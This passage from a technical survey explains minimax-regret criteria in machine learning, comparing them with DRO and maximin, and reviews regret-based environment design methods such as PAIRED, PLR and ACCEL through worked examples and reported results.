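Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO makes what they consider the better choice. It has two distributions and three models, here called F, G and H. The table uses 0.51 for H's loss in the first distribution, which is slightly above 0.5 in their example.

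| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

DRO selects H. Minimax regret selects G, which is better than H by 0.01 in the first distribution but worse by 0.5 in the second. It selects G because F sets a benchmark of zero in the first distribution, even though F does terribly in the second. Without F, the benchmark in the first distribution would be 0.5, the worst regret would be 0.5 for G and 0.01 for H, and minimax regret would also select H. Agarwal and Zhang suspect that this can happen in practice when the best model differs greatly between distributions, possibly because some of these best models overfit.

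### Training on regret

Their method, minimax regret optimisation, assumes that the distribution met in use is a reweighting of the training distribution, and that no case becomes more than B times as common. The designer supplies a finite list of such reweightings. The program first finds the lowest training loss that any model reaches under each one, which serves as the benchmark. Then a learner and an adversary take turns:

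1. The learner fits a model to the training data, averaged over the reweightings with the adversary's current weights.
2. The adversary updates its weights as in group DRO, but uses regret, the model's loss under each reweighting minus the benchmark, in place of loss.

After many rounds, the result is a random draw from all the models fitted along the way.

For bounded losses that change smoothly with the prediction, Agarwal and Zhang prove that with high probability the model's regret under every reweighting on the list is at most

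best achievable worst-case regret + a term of order B/√n

where n is the number of training examples and the constant depends on how rich the set of models and the list are. If some model does nearly as well as possible under every reweighting, the method finds one that is almost as good. If no such model exists, the first term is large and more data will not reduce it.

The comparable guarantee for DRO limits the loss under each reweighting to the lowest achievable worst-case loss plus a similar term. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean that all the distributions share, but their variances differ. The regret bound then limits the loss in each distribution to that distribution's own variance plus the error term. The DRO bound uses the largest variance for every distribution, so it is very loose for those with low variance.

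Regret is also easier to estimate from a sample because it compares two models on the same examples, so much of the noise in their losses cancels. For squared loss, and a set of models that includes every average of its members, the error term shrinks to order B/n, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. Agarwal and Zhang prove that DRO's worst-case loss cannot in general approach its optimum faster than 1/√n, even under these assumptions. They also propose a version of the regret objective that divides each regret by a measure of how heavily the distribution reweights the data, so that one distribution far from the training data does not weaken the guarantee for the others.

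The drawback is that every round requires fitting a model to the whole weighted sample, and Agarwal and Zhang recommend about n² rounds to make the optimisation error negligible. With 10,000 examples, that is about 100 million fits. The amount of computation also grows in proportion to the number of reweightings.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, removed the repeated fitting. They call regret "excess risk" ("regret" has another meaning in online learning). They train one reference model for each distribution alongside the shared model. At every step, the program draws a fresh example from each distribution, updates the reference models, and estimates regret as the shared model's loss minus the reference model's loss. The estimate is too low at first because the reference models are not yet fully trained, but they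 improve quickly enough for the method to work. For convex losses and m distributions, the error after t steps is of order √(log m / t), apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, but Zhang and colleagues note that researchers had already used similar methods in stages for language models, including DoReMi, which has a reference model.

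Hastings and colleagues avoid the benchmarks altogether. They add a second model f that tries to predict the first model's errors. If Y is the outcome and h the prediction, the adversary picks the distribution and the f for which the average of

2 × (Y − h) × f − f²

is highest, and the learner picks h to make this maximum as low as possible. Take the estimate 0.3 and the coin. Y − 0.3 is 0.2 on average, so the expression averages 0.4f − f². Its maximum, at f = 0.2, is 0.04, which is exactly the squared distance from 0.3 to the coin's mean. The coin's variance has disappeared because Y enters only through its average. On the CelebA photographs, their method performed about as well as existing ones, and its computing time grew much less with the number of groups. It relies on the assumption that for each distribution some available model comes close to the true averages.

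### Options that nobody chooses

The trouble with model F is an instance of an old objection to minimax regret. An option's regret depends on the menu of options it competes with, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose the designer choosing among policies A, B and C learns of a fourth policy, D, which fails in E1 and E2 and is perfect in E3.

| Policy | E1 | E2 | E3 | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
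|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |

Adding D raises the best achievable score in E3 from 0.10 to 1.0. All three original policies now have a large regret there, and C's is the smallest by 0.05. The minimax-regret choice therefore changes from B to C, even though B still scores 0.5 higher than C in both E1 and E2. D is not chosen because its maximum regret is the largest of the four.

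This switch depends on the designer being unable to randomise. If randomising is allowed, the best mixture leaves out C and plays A with probability 0.20, B with 0.35 and D with 0.45, which lowers the largest regret to about 0.52. A defender of minimax regret can say that D was relevant because it showed that E3 is solvable, and that a designer who can randomise uses this information sensibly. That defence does not apply to a designer who has to deploy a single policy.

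Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example in which adding an option makes the minimax-regret choice riskier. A robot delivering cupcakes has fallen and broken either one or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, stopping to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999 in the same two cases, and going back is worth 0 in both. Checking has the smallest worst-case regret, 4,999, against 10,000 for the other two. Now add an option worth 20,000 if one is broken and −20,000 if ten are. The worst-case regret of continuing is still 10,000, but that of checking rises to 14,999, so the robot continues without checking.

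Someone who chooses which options to compare can exploit this. For planning with a finite list of scenarios, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. In the original table, adding a policy that scores 3 in E1 and −3 in E2 would make A the minimax-regret choice. Maximin doesn't have this weakness, because an option's worst score doesn't depend on the other options.

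However, an option can affect the others' regret only if it is strictly the best in some situation. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which a shop adds a clearly inferior product to make a similar one look attractive. In supervised learning, the menu is the set of models that training may choose from, so enlarging it can change which of two existing models has the lower worst-case regret, even if training never selects a new one.

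### Which principle to give up

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate the axioms that Milnor used to compare the criteria. Maximin and minimax regret share several of them. For any menu, both rank all the options consistently, rank an option higher if it scores higher in every state, and ignore the labels on states. Both also ignore the splitting of a state into two identical ones, and both rate an even mixture of two equally good options at least as highly as either option alone. Together with a technical condition on continuity, these axioms leave room for several criteria. Two further principles decide between them:

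- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option never changes the ranking of the others.
- Independence: suppose that a coin toss decides whether the choice counts at all, and that otherwise the person receives a payoff that depends on the state but not on the choice. The ranking of the options should be the same as without the coin toss.

Suppose option A pays 0 in one state and 20 in another, while option B pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects B. If a fair coin decides whether the choice counts, and the payoff is otherwise 100 in the first state and 0 in the second, the expected payoffs become 50 and 10 for A and 50.5 and 5 for B, so maximin selects A. Minimax regret selects A in both cases because the added payoff is the same for both options and cancels out of the regret.

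| Principle | Average with equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a state changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence | Yes | No | Yes |

The proof for minimax regret relies on Independence, under which adding a fixed amount to every score in a state doesn't change the ranking. Adding 0.2 to the scores in E2 and 0.9 to those in E3 makes the best score 1.0 in all three environments of the original table. The worst scores are then 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, so B ranks first. When the best score is the same in every state, the option with the highest worst score also has the smallest worst regret, so Milnor's argument for maximin applies. That argument adds options to the menu, which doesn't change the ranking here as long as no added option is the only best one in any state. Puppe and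 Schlag show that minimax regret is the only criterion that satisfies this weaker form of menu independence together with Independence and the shared axioms.

No criterion can satisfy the shared axioms and both principles, because it would have to be minimax regret, which violates the first principle. Stoye (2011), in a unified treatment of the common statistical criteria, likewise found that Independence is the axiom that separates minimax regret from maximin. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye uses violations of menu independence to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person does not reduce to a single probability distribution. A critic can accept that people who don't know the probabilities choose this way without agreeing that they should. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes formally that a minimax-regret chooser has no single ranking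 of options, only a rule that picks from each menu.

Puppe and Schlag add that the axioms single out maximin or minimax regret only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap between states. If every outcome in a recession is worse than every outcome in a boom, for example, the axioms even permit a rule that ignores recessions. Puppe and Schlag also give a pricing problem in which regret is more useful. A firm with a unit cost of 1 faces one customer willing to pay up to 4, and doesn't know its rival's price. Prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all have a worst-case profit of zero, so maximin ranks them equally, while minimax regret selects 3.

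### Plans that come apart

Independence can also be read as a condition on choices made over time. In the coin-toss example, a maximin chooser picks one option before the toss but prefers the other after learning that the choice counts. Minimax regret avoids that reversal but produces a different one, because the menu of options shrinks as the plan is carried out. Halpern and Leung's *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) uses the example of a student whose exam in two days may be easy or hard. The payoffs here are one set that fits their conditions.

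| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The student decides to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, studying both days is no longer possible, so the best payoff for a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. Studying now has a regret of 3 and playing has a regret of 2, so the student plays again. The student ends up with the plan that looked worst at the start, without having learned anything new.

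One remedy, from Halpern and Leung, is to keep forgone options in the comparison. Measured against all three original plans, studying on the second day has a regret of 6 and playing has a regret of 8, so the student studies. Halpern and Leung prove that this always prevents reversals when no new information arrives. Critics usually object that options which no longer exist should not matter to a rational person, just as they object to counting payoffs in events that did not happen. Another remedy is for a student who foresees that the second day will go badly to compare only the plans they would actually carry out, which leads them to study on both days.

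Suppose a passer-by now tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which is much likelier if one cupcake is broken than if ten are. If the robot applies Bayes' rule to each hypothesis separately, it learns nothing about the number broken, because each hypothesis already fixes that number. Halpern and Leung therefore give each hypothesis a weight proportional to the probability it gave the evidence. The weights become 1 for one broken cupcake and about 0.39 for ten. The robot multiplies regrets by these weights, which reduces the worst regret of continuing from 10,000 to about 3,900, while that of checking stays at 4,999. The robot therefore continues, this time for a good reason. As evidence from a stable source accumulates, the rule approaches ordinary maximisation of the average. It can still produce reversals, even with forgone options in the menu. Preventing them requires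 a further condition on the beliefs, similar to rectangularity.

Lim and Park give a medical example. In a trial with 1,100 patients, 99 of the 100 who received a new treatment recovered, as did 550 of the 1,000 who received the old one. When a fair coin assigns each patient, the minimax-regret rule compares how far the number of recoveries in each group exceeds half the group's size. The excess is 49 for the new treatment and 50 for the old, so the rule selects the old treatment, even though only 55% of its patients recovered, compared with 99% for the new one. This happens because the least favourable distribution gives probability only to states in which the two recovery rates differ by about 0.023. No data can shift that probability to other states, although the observed difference in the trial was 0.44.

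The example is extreme, since a fair coin would almost never split 1,100 patients into groups of 100 and 1,000. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 patients and found a non-negligible probability that the rule selects the old treatment while a standard significance test favours the new one, especially when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1.

They propose to define the criterion by working backwards from the later stage. For each possible set of data, the decision maker takes the states that remain plausible, such as those in a confidence region, and chooses the action with the smallest worst regret over them. In the trial, every plausible state favours the new treatment. The criterion for the original plan is then the average of these worst regrets over the data the decision maker expects to see, so the plan and the later choice always agree. This approach loses the guarantee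 over all states, and the decision maker must have some idea in advance of what the data will look like. Lim and Park note that planning everything beforehand makes most sense for people who can commit to their plan. That describes a developer who trains a policy once and deploys it unchanged, but not one who retrains whenever new data arrive.

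## PAIRED: an adversary that builds hard but solvable environments

Minimax regret optimisation requires the designer to list the possible distributions in advance. A simulator can produce far more situations than anyone could list, and an agent would learn nothing from many of them. Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design (UED), the problem of choosing among them automatically. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains another program to build the situations and rewards it for the agent's regret.

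### An environment with free parameters

In UED, the designer supplies an environment with some features left open. Formally, this is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state, plus a set Θ of free parameters that can change how the environment behaves. A level is one complete setting of these parameters.

In the main experiments by Dennis and colleagues, the environment is a grid with 169 free tiles, and the parameters are the positions of the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls. The agent sees a patch of 5 × 5 tiles and has to find the goal. Parameters can also vary between time steps, so a level can be a sequence, such as the forces that push on a robot during an episode.

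A UED method is a rule Λ that maps the agent's current policy π to a probability distribution over levels. Training draws levels from Λ(π), improves the policy on them, and repeats with the improved policy. Domain randomisation, the counterpart of Laplace's principle, ignores the policy and draws levels uniformly. A worst-case adversary puts all probability on the level where the current policy scores lowest, and a regret adversary favours the level where that policy's regret is highest.

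Dennis and colleagues mix the highest-regret level with a baseline distribution to make the regret rule match minimax regret exactly. They set the proportions so that the policy with the best average score under its own mixture also has the smallest worst-case regret.

Domain randomisation fails in mazes because random walls rarely form anything like a room or a corridor. With 50 walls scattered over 169 tiles, the chance that ten particular tiles all hold a wall is about 1 in 390,000. *PAIRED* (2021), a blog post by Jaques and Dennis, shows an agent that trained on random levels and then could not find the goal in a simple four-room layout. It had spent too little time near such walls to learn to walk around them.

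### Why a worst-case adversary walls off the goal

An agent in these mazes scores 0 if it never reaches the goal. If it reaches the goal after M steps, it scores 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where T is the maximum episode length. The table uses T = 250 and compares two adversaries' payoffs on the same four mazes. The worst-case adversary's payoff is the negative of the agent's score, and the regret adversary's payoff is the agent's regret.

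| Maze | Agent's score | Best achievable score | Worst-case adversary's payoff | Regret adversary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 10 steps away, agent fails | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Goal 100 steps away, agent fails | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 10 steps away, agent succeeds | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |

The worst-case adversary gets the same reward for every maze the agent fails, so at first it has no incentive to choose one over another. Once the agent learns to solve the short maze, the adversary's reward for that maze drops by 0.96. Only walling off the goal always gives the adversary the maximum reward, and this takes at most four walls. An agent that trains on such mazes scores 0 whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

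The maximin criterion is at fault, not the training. It can rank a policy that always fails above one that sometimes succeeds, just as it ranked doing nothing above a task that might be worth −1.

Worst-case adversaries are still in use, with added safeguards. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both the environments and the agent's policies as Python programs. Each round, it generates several variants of the latest environment and keeps the one where the current policies succeed least. The agent picks at random among all its policies so far, with probabilities chosen to maximise its lowest success rate across all the environments so far, so it keeps the ability to solve old ones. Sygkounas and colleagues had to write their own checks to reject impossible mazes, and they suggest using regret to avoid generating them.

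### Three learners

The regret column of the table requires the best achievable score in each maze, which nobody knows for a level that the adversary has just invented. PAIRED replaces it with the score of a second agent. The agent that the designer wants to train is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist, which is on the adversary's side. All three start out untrained, and each round of training does the following:

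1. The adversary builds a level. In the mazes it places the agent, then the goal, then the walls, one object at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in that same level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning update changes the protagonist to lower the estimated regret, and changes the antagonist and the adversary to raise it.

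The adversary gets no reward if the goal is walled off, because both agents score 0, or if both agents solve the level equally well. It is rewarded only for levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist either fails or solves less well.

Among those levels, the easiest gives the adversary the highest reward. If the antagonist plays perfectly and the protagonist fails, the adversary's reward is the antagonist's score, which is 0.96 for the goal 10 steps away and 0.64 for the goal 100 steps away. Once the protagonist has learned the short maze, the adversary has to build a slightly longer one to keep getting rewarded. The resulting curriculum starts easy and becomes harder without anyone setting a schedule. This argument depends on the agents scoring higher for faster solutions. If every success scored 1, the adversary would get the same reward for any level that the antagonist solves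 and the protagonist fails.

Using the antagonist's best episode and the protagonist's average makes the regret estimate less noisy, according to Dennis and colleagues, but it also changes what is being estimated. Suppose two equally good agents each solve a level half the time, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and each plays four episodes. The antagonist's best score is then 0.94 on average and the protagonist's mean is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44 although neither agent is better. This estimate is reasonable if one success is enough to show that the level is solvable, but it can also reward the adversary for any level that the agents solve unreliably.

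The estimate also gives the adversary no reward for either an unsolvable level or one that the antagonist has not yet learned to solve, so training can proceed only if the adversary's early levels include some that an untrained agent can solve by luck. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that moved through the grid tile by tile and chose what to put on each. Its agents learned to solve mazes with shortest paths of at most about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version that chose a location for each object. They suspect that the untrained tile-by-tile adversary's random choices mostly produced impossible mazes, which gave neither the agents nor the adversary anything to learn from.

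Step 4 also has a practical difficulty, because an agent's regret depends partly on how the other agent plays, which it cannot observe or control. In the experiments on how complex the mazes became, Dennis and colleagues got better results when both agents trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the adversary trained on regret. In the experiments on unfamiliar mazes, the best version trained all three on regret.

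### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove two theorems about this approach. One applies to the minimax-regret criterion however it is optimised. Suppose every score counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is larger than the spread of scores within either class. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy.

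The policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret of at most the spread of the success scores on those levels, and at most the spread of the failure scores on unsolvable ones. Both spreads are smaller than the gap, so its worst-case regret is too. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least the gap there, so it cannot minimize worst-case regret.

The maze reward does not meet the condition. Failures score 0 and successes score from 0.1 to almost 1, so the gap between failure and the lowest success is 0.1, while the spread among successes is about 0.9. This can change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose there are two mazes, one open and one winding, and two policies. The direct policy heads straight for open space, which solves the open maze in 10 steps but fails in the winding one. The careful policy follows the walls and takes 150 steps in the open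 maze and 200 in the winding one, where 200 is the fewest possible.

| Policy | Score, open maze | Score, winding maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Careful | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Minimax regret selects the direct policy, although it fails a maze that the careful one solves. Making the reward depend less on speed fixes this. If the reward for success is 1 − 0.4 × M/T, every success scores at least 0.6 and successful scores differ by at most 0.4, so the theorem applies. Minimax regret then selects the careful policy, whose largest regret is about 0.22, compared with 0.68 for the direct one. The adversary still gets more reward from easy mazes than from hard ones, so the curriculum argument still holds.

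The guarantee is also weaker for randomised policies, because the theorem concerns expected scores. The lottery among five risky policies counts as a success in every environment, although one run in five fails completely. The neural-network policies that PAIRED trains do choose their actions at random during training.

The assumption that a single policy can solve every solvable level is also strong when the agent sees only part of the maze. Two levels may look the same but need different actions, so any policy will have some regret on at least one of them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) examines how such levels can stall learning.

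### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Dennis and colleagues' other theorem concerns Nash equilibria of PAIRED's training game, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the three learners reach such an equilibrium, and the antagonist and the adversary could not do better against the protagonist by changing their strategies together, then the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

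The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player who picks both a level and a way of solving it. This player does best by picking the level where the protagonist's regret is highest and solving it perfectly, so the estimated regret equals the true regret. The protagonist loses exactly what this player gains, so by the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium policy minimizes its worst-case regret.

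Without the condition on joint changes, the guarantee is only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since it could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to zero. Two incompetent agents can satisfy this. Suppose that both can walk in a straight line, neither can turn a corner, and the adversary builds a straight corridor. The protagonist already gets the top score, so the antagonist cannot beat it by learning to turn, and the adversary gains nothing by adding a corner that neither agent can pass. This is an equilibrium, and the protagonist never learns to turn. To escape it, the antagonist would have to learn to turn corners at the same time as the adversary starts building them.

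*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies the method to web pages, makes the same point about training. If the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can no longer teach the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues also worried about this and tried to strengthen the antagonist. In one version, several agents played each level and the best served as the antagonist. In another, whichever of two agents was ahead took that role. Both versions beat domain randomisation and the worst-case adversary on hard mazes, but did worse than plain PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an antagonist whose identity keeps changing cannot coordinate with the adversary.

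### The experiments of 2020

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a worst-case adversary that built its levels the same way. They measured the length of the shortest path through the hardest mazes each agent solved during training. This length kept growing under PAIRED, while the worst-case adversary did about as well as domain randomisation.

They then tested the agents without further training on six kinds of maze, including two difficult hand-designed ones called Labyrinth and Maze. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and gave each trained agent ten attempts per maze.

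| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

All three methods did well on the easier tests, except that the worst-case adversary did clearly worse in mazes with 50 random walls. Each method had 50 attempts at each hard maze, so 18% is nine successes. The test mazes were new to the agents, but Dennis and colleagues had chosen the training settings using validation mazes that included a different labyrinth and a different maze. The results therefore measure how well the methods transfer after some tuning on similar tasks.

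The second experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary added a twisting force to each joint at every time step. Over the first 300 rounds, Dennis and colleagues raised the limit on this force from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength, and then continued with no other restraint. The worst-case adversary then made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. When they tested the policies with different robot mass and friction, the PAIRED policies performed better than those from the worst-case adversary, which did poorly.

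Later work extended PAIRED from toy tasks to web navigation. Jaques and Dennis report that an improved version, trained on generated websites of increasing complexity, succeeded on 75% of standard web-navigation tasks, four times the rate of the strongest curriculum baseline.

### When training falls short of equilibrium

PAIRED trains three neural networks that keep changing in response to one another, so training may never converge. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traces PAIRED's practical weaknesses to two failures.

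PAIRED's adversary can stop exploring. It has to place dozens of objects before it receives a single reward, and it tends to settle early on a narrow range of designs. In one set of maze experiments, its levels contained fewer and fewer walls as training went on.

In the other, the protagonist falls behind. The clearest case was a car-racing game in which the adversary drew the tracks and soon found some where the antagonist did well and the protagonist did badly. Since the adversary's reward was highest on easy levels, it made the tracks simpler. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist managed easily, even though both agents used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks. The higher reward for easy levels, which should produce a curriculum, instead kept the protagonist on levels from which it was not learning, because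 the adversary had no incentive to change them.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. They gave the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, which rewards a network for keeping its choices varied. They also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which by construction can already solve the levels. The table gives success rates after training on mazes with 25 walls. It includes Robust PLR, a method from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that replays promising random levels instead of learning to build them.

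| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean over 12 test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with imitation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Plain PAIRED did worse here than in 2020, but the conditions differed. The 2020 agents trained with up to 50 walls, and Dennis and colleagues had chosen an entropy bonus for the adversary in their transfer tests, while the new plain PAIRED runs had none. With only five runs per method, the figures for single mazes are uncertain. The best fix also depended on the task. In car racing, the best version had the two agents imitate each other, and it beat Robust PLR. In mazes with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation.

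Replay methods have nevertheless tended to perform better. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the adversary's single delayed reward, which gives little indication of which of its many choices mattered. Choices that affect parts of the maze the agent never visits add only noise. Their adversary builds each part of the level when the agent first sees it, and gets credit for what happens next.

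With a new regret estimate, this approach matched or beat replay methods in small mazes. It did much better in large mazes, where random generation rarely produces the hardest levels, such as those where a locked door blocks the only route. The new estimate uses the agent's own predictions of its score instead of an antagonist, so it can be high for an impossible level. Mead and colleagues therefore give no credit for levels the agent has never solved, which also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for it.

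The adversary can also favour the antagonist, its ally. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount an attempt to use PAIRED for robot control with an adversary that changed the resistance of a joint during the episode. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. The researchers never established how, but the adversary may have recognised the agents by the states they visited, and the antagonist may have learned to return to states that identified it.

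The two agents were then playing different levels, so the difference in their scores no longer measured regret. In the published hopper experiment, the adversary observed only the time step and both agents received the same forces, so it could not favour either agent.

### Can training be made to converge?

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that these problems are inherent in the objective. The equilibrium theorem treats the game as a table with a row for each possible policy, where players can mix rows freely. Gradient training instead adjusts neural network parameters, and a network with parameters halfway between those of two others does not behave like a mixture of them. The minimax theorem therefore does not apply, and the learners are unlikely to reach an equilibrium.

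Monette and colleagues replace the level-building network with a list of weighted levels. The agent trains on levels drawn according to the weights, and the adversary raises the weights of levels with high regret. This is close to group DRO, with levels as groups and regret in place of loss. They add an entropy bonus to keep the weights spread out, and they let the adversary learn much faster than the agent so that its weights are nearly always the best response to the agent's current policy. They prove that, under these conditions, training passes through a policy where the worst-case objective is almost flat, meaning that no small change to the network improves it much.

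That is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but it is weaker than the equilibrium theorem. A flat point may be a poor local solution, and the guarantee covers some policy reached during training, not necessarily the last one. Halving the allowed slope can multiply the number of steps by sixteen. The guarantee also assumes a fixed list of levels, a policy that gives every action some minimum probability, and a zero-sum game between the agent and the adversary.

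Monette and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions to get good results in practice, for example by adding new levels to the list during training. Their method beat earlier ones on two of three benchmarks. In mazes, where a program can calculate the true regret, the version that used it was by far the best on the hardest solvable levels. But on a harder benchmark of grid puzzles, the gain appeared only with a different score, for which their proof does not hold.

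### Environments written by language models

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model both to write training environments as code and to learn from them. Unlike a maze's fixed set of parameters, code can describe almost any environment. The model also writes a hint for each environment, which may suggest a strategy but must not give the answer. It then attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the difference in average reward is a proxy for regret. This difference is still zero if the environment is impossible or the model has already mastered it, because the hint doesn't help in either case.

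The hinted copy replaces the antagonist, so it cannot fall behind or run ahead as a separately trained agent can. But a hint can mislead, and the estimated regret was sometimes negative for the smaller models, so Liu and colleagues count negative values as zero. They also give regret only 40% of the weight in the reward for writing environments. The other 60% favours environments that the model solves 40% to 60% of the time.

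A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2 on eight held-out tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning before training, 53.0 after training on the best fixed set of environments, and 58.3 after training with SPADE. Most of the gain came on puzzles resembling the generated games, and scores on competition mathematics rose by about one point. The comparison does not isolate the effect of regret, because SPADE also draws ideas from a large collection of documents and keeps a memory of earlier environments. However, Liu and colleagues report that regret from hints did better than a signal based on learning progress.

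Under idealised assumptions, the model at an equilibrium provably does as well as possible without hints in every valid environment. In practice, the writer and solver share weights, so every update to the writer also changes the solver, and training does not have the separate players described in the proof.

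## Choosing training levels by estimated regret

PAIRED depends on training an adversary to build good levels, and this training tends to go wrong. A simpler approach is to generate levels at random, estimate how much the current agent could gain from each, and train on the levels with the highest estimates.

### Replaying promising levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced this approach, known as PLR. It needs only a generator that can reproduce a level from its number. The program keeps a list of the levels the agent has played, with a score for each and the time of the last visit. Every training episode has three steps:

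1. The program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay one from the list.
2. The agent plays the level, and its policy learns from the episode.
3. The program calculates the level's score from that episode and records the time.

The score relies on the agent's value function V(s), a learned prediction of the reward still to come from state s. After each step, the program compares the prediction with what followed. The temporal-difference (TD) error is

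δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. PLR's original score combines the errors from each step onwards, ignores the sign of the result, and averages over the episode. Jiang and colleagues reason that an agent's results vary most on levels at the limit of its ability, so its predictions are often wrong there. On hopeless levels it soon learns to predict failure, and the errors are small.

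To choose a level to replay, the program ranks the levels by score and usually makes each level's chance proportional to 1/rank. It also gives some weight to levels it has not visited recently, because scores go out of date as the agent improves. Suppose the agent last played the levels ranked first, second and third 0, 10 and 40 episodes ago. Ranking alone gives them chances of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If 30% of the weight is instead proportional to the time since the last visit, the chances become 0.38, 0.25 and 0.37.

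Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game, and PLR significantly improved scores on new levels in 10 of the 16. When the researchers combined PLR with a method that alters the game's images during training, test scores were over 76% higher than with standard training.

### Learning only from screened levels

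In the original PLR, the agent also learns from each new random level. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* shows that this weakens its worst-case guarantee. The analysis treats the program as two teachers. With probability p a curator picks the level with the highest regret, and otherwise a generator picks a random level. If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's largest regret is within

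2 × (1 − p) × (highest score − lowest score)

of the smallest possible. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and half the levels are replays, this margin is 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. With 95% replays the margin is 0.1.

Robust PLR removes the margin by training the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new level, but only so that the program can score it. Although this discards training data, it improved the results. In a car-racing game where half the levels were replays, Robust PLR made half as many updates as ordinary PLR and scored significantly higher on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. In mazes, both versions did much better after 250 million training steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

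The guarantee still holds only if the curator maximises true regret and training reaches an equilibrium. The curator can only estimate regret, and nobody has proved that training reaches an equilibrium.

### Editing levels instead of drawing new ones

Random generation rarely produces complicated levels, and PLR cannot improve on a good level once it has found one. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added editing. Their method, ACCEL, usually starts from very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and repeats these steps:

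1. The program either draws a new level, which the agent plays only for scoring, or replays a stored one, from which the agent learns.
2. After a replay, the program makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal.
3. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it.
4. The program stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high enough.

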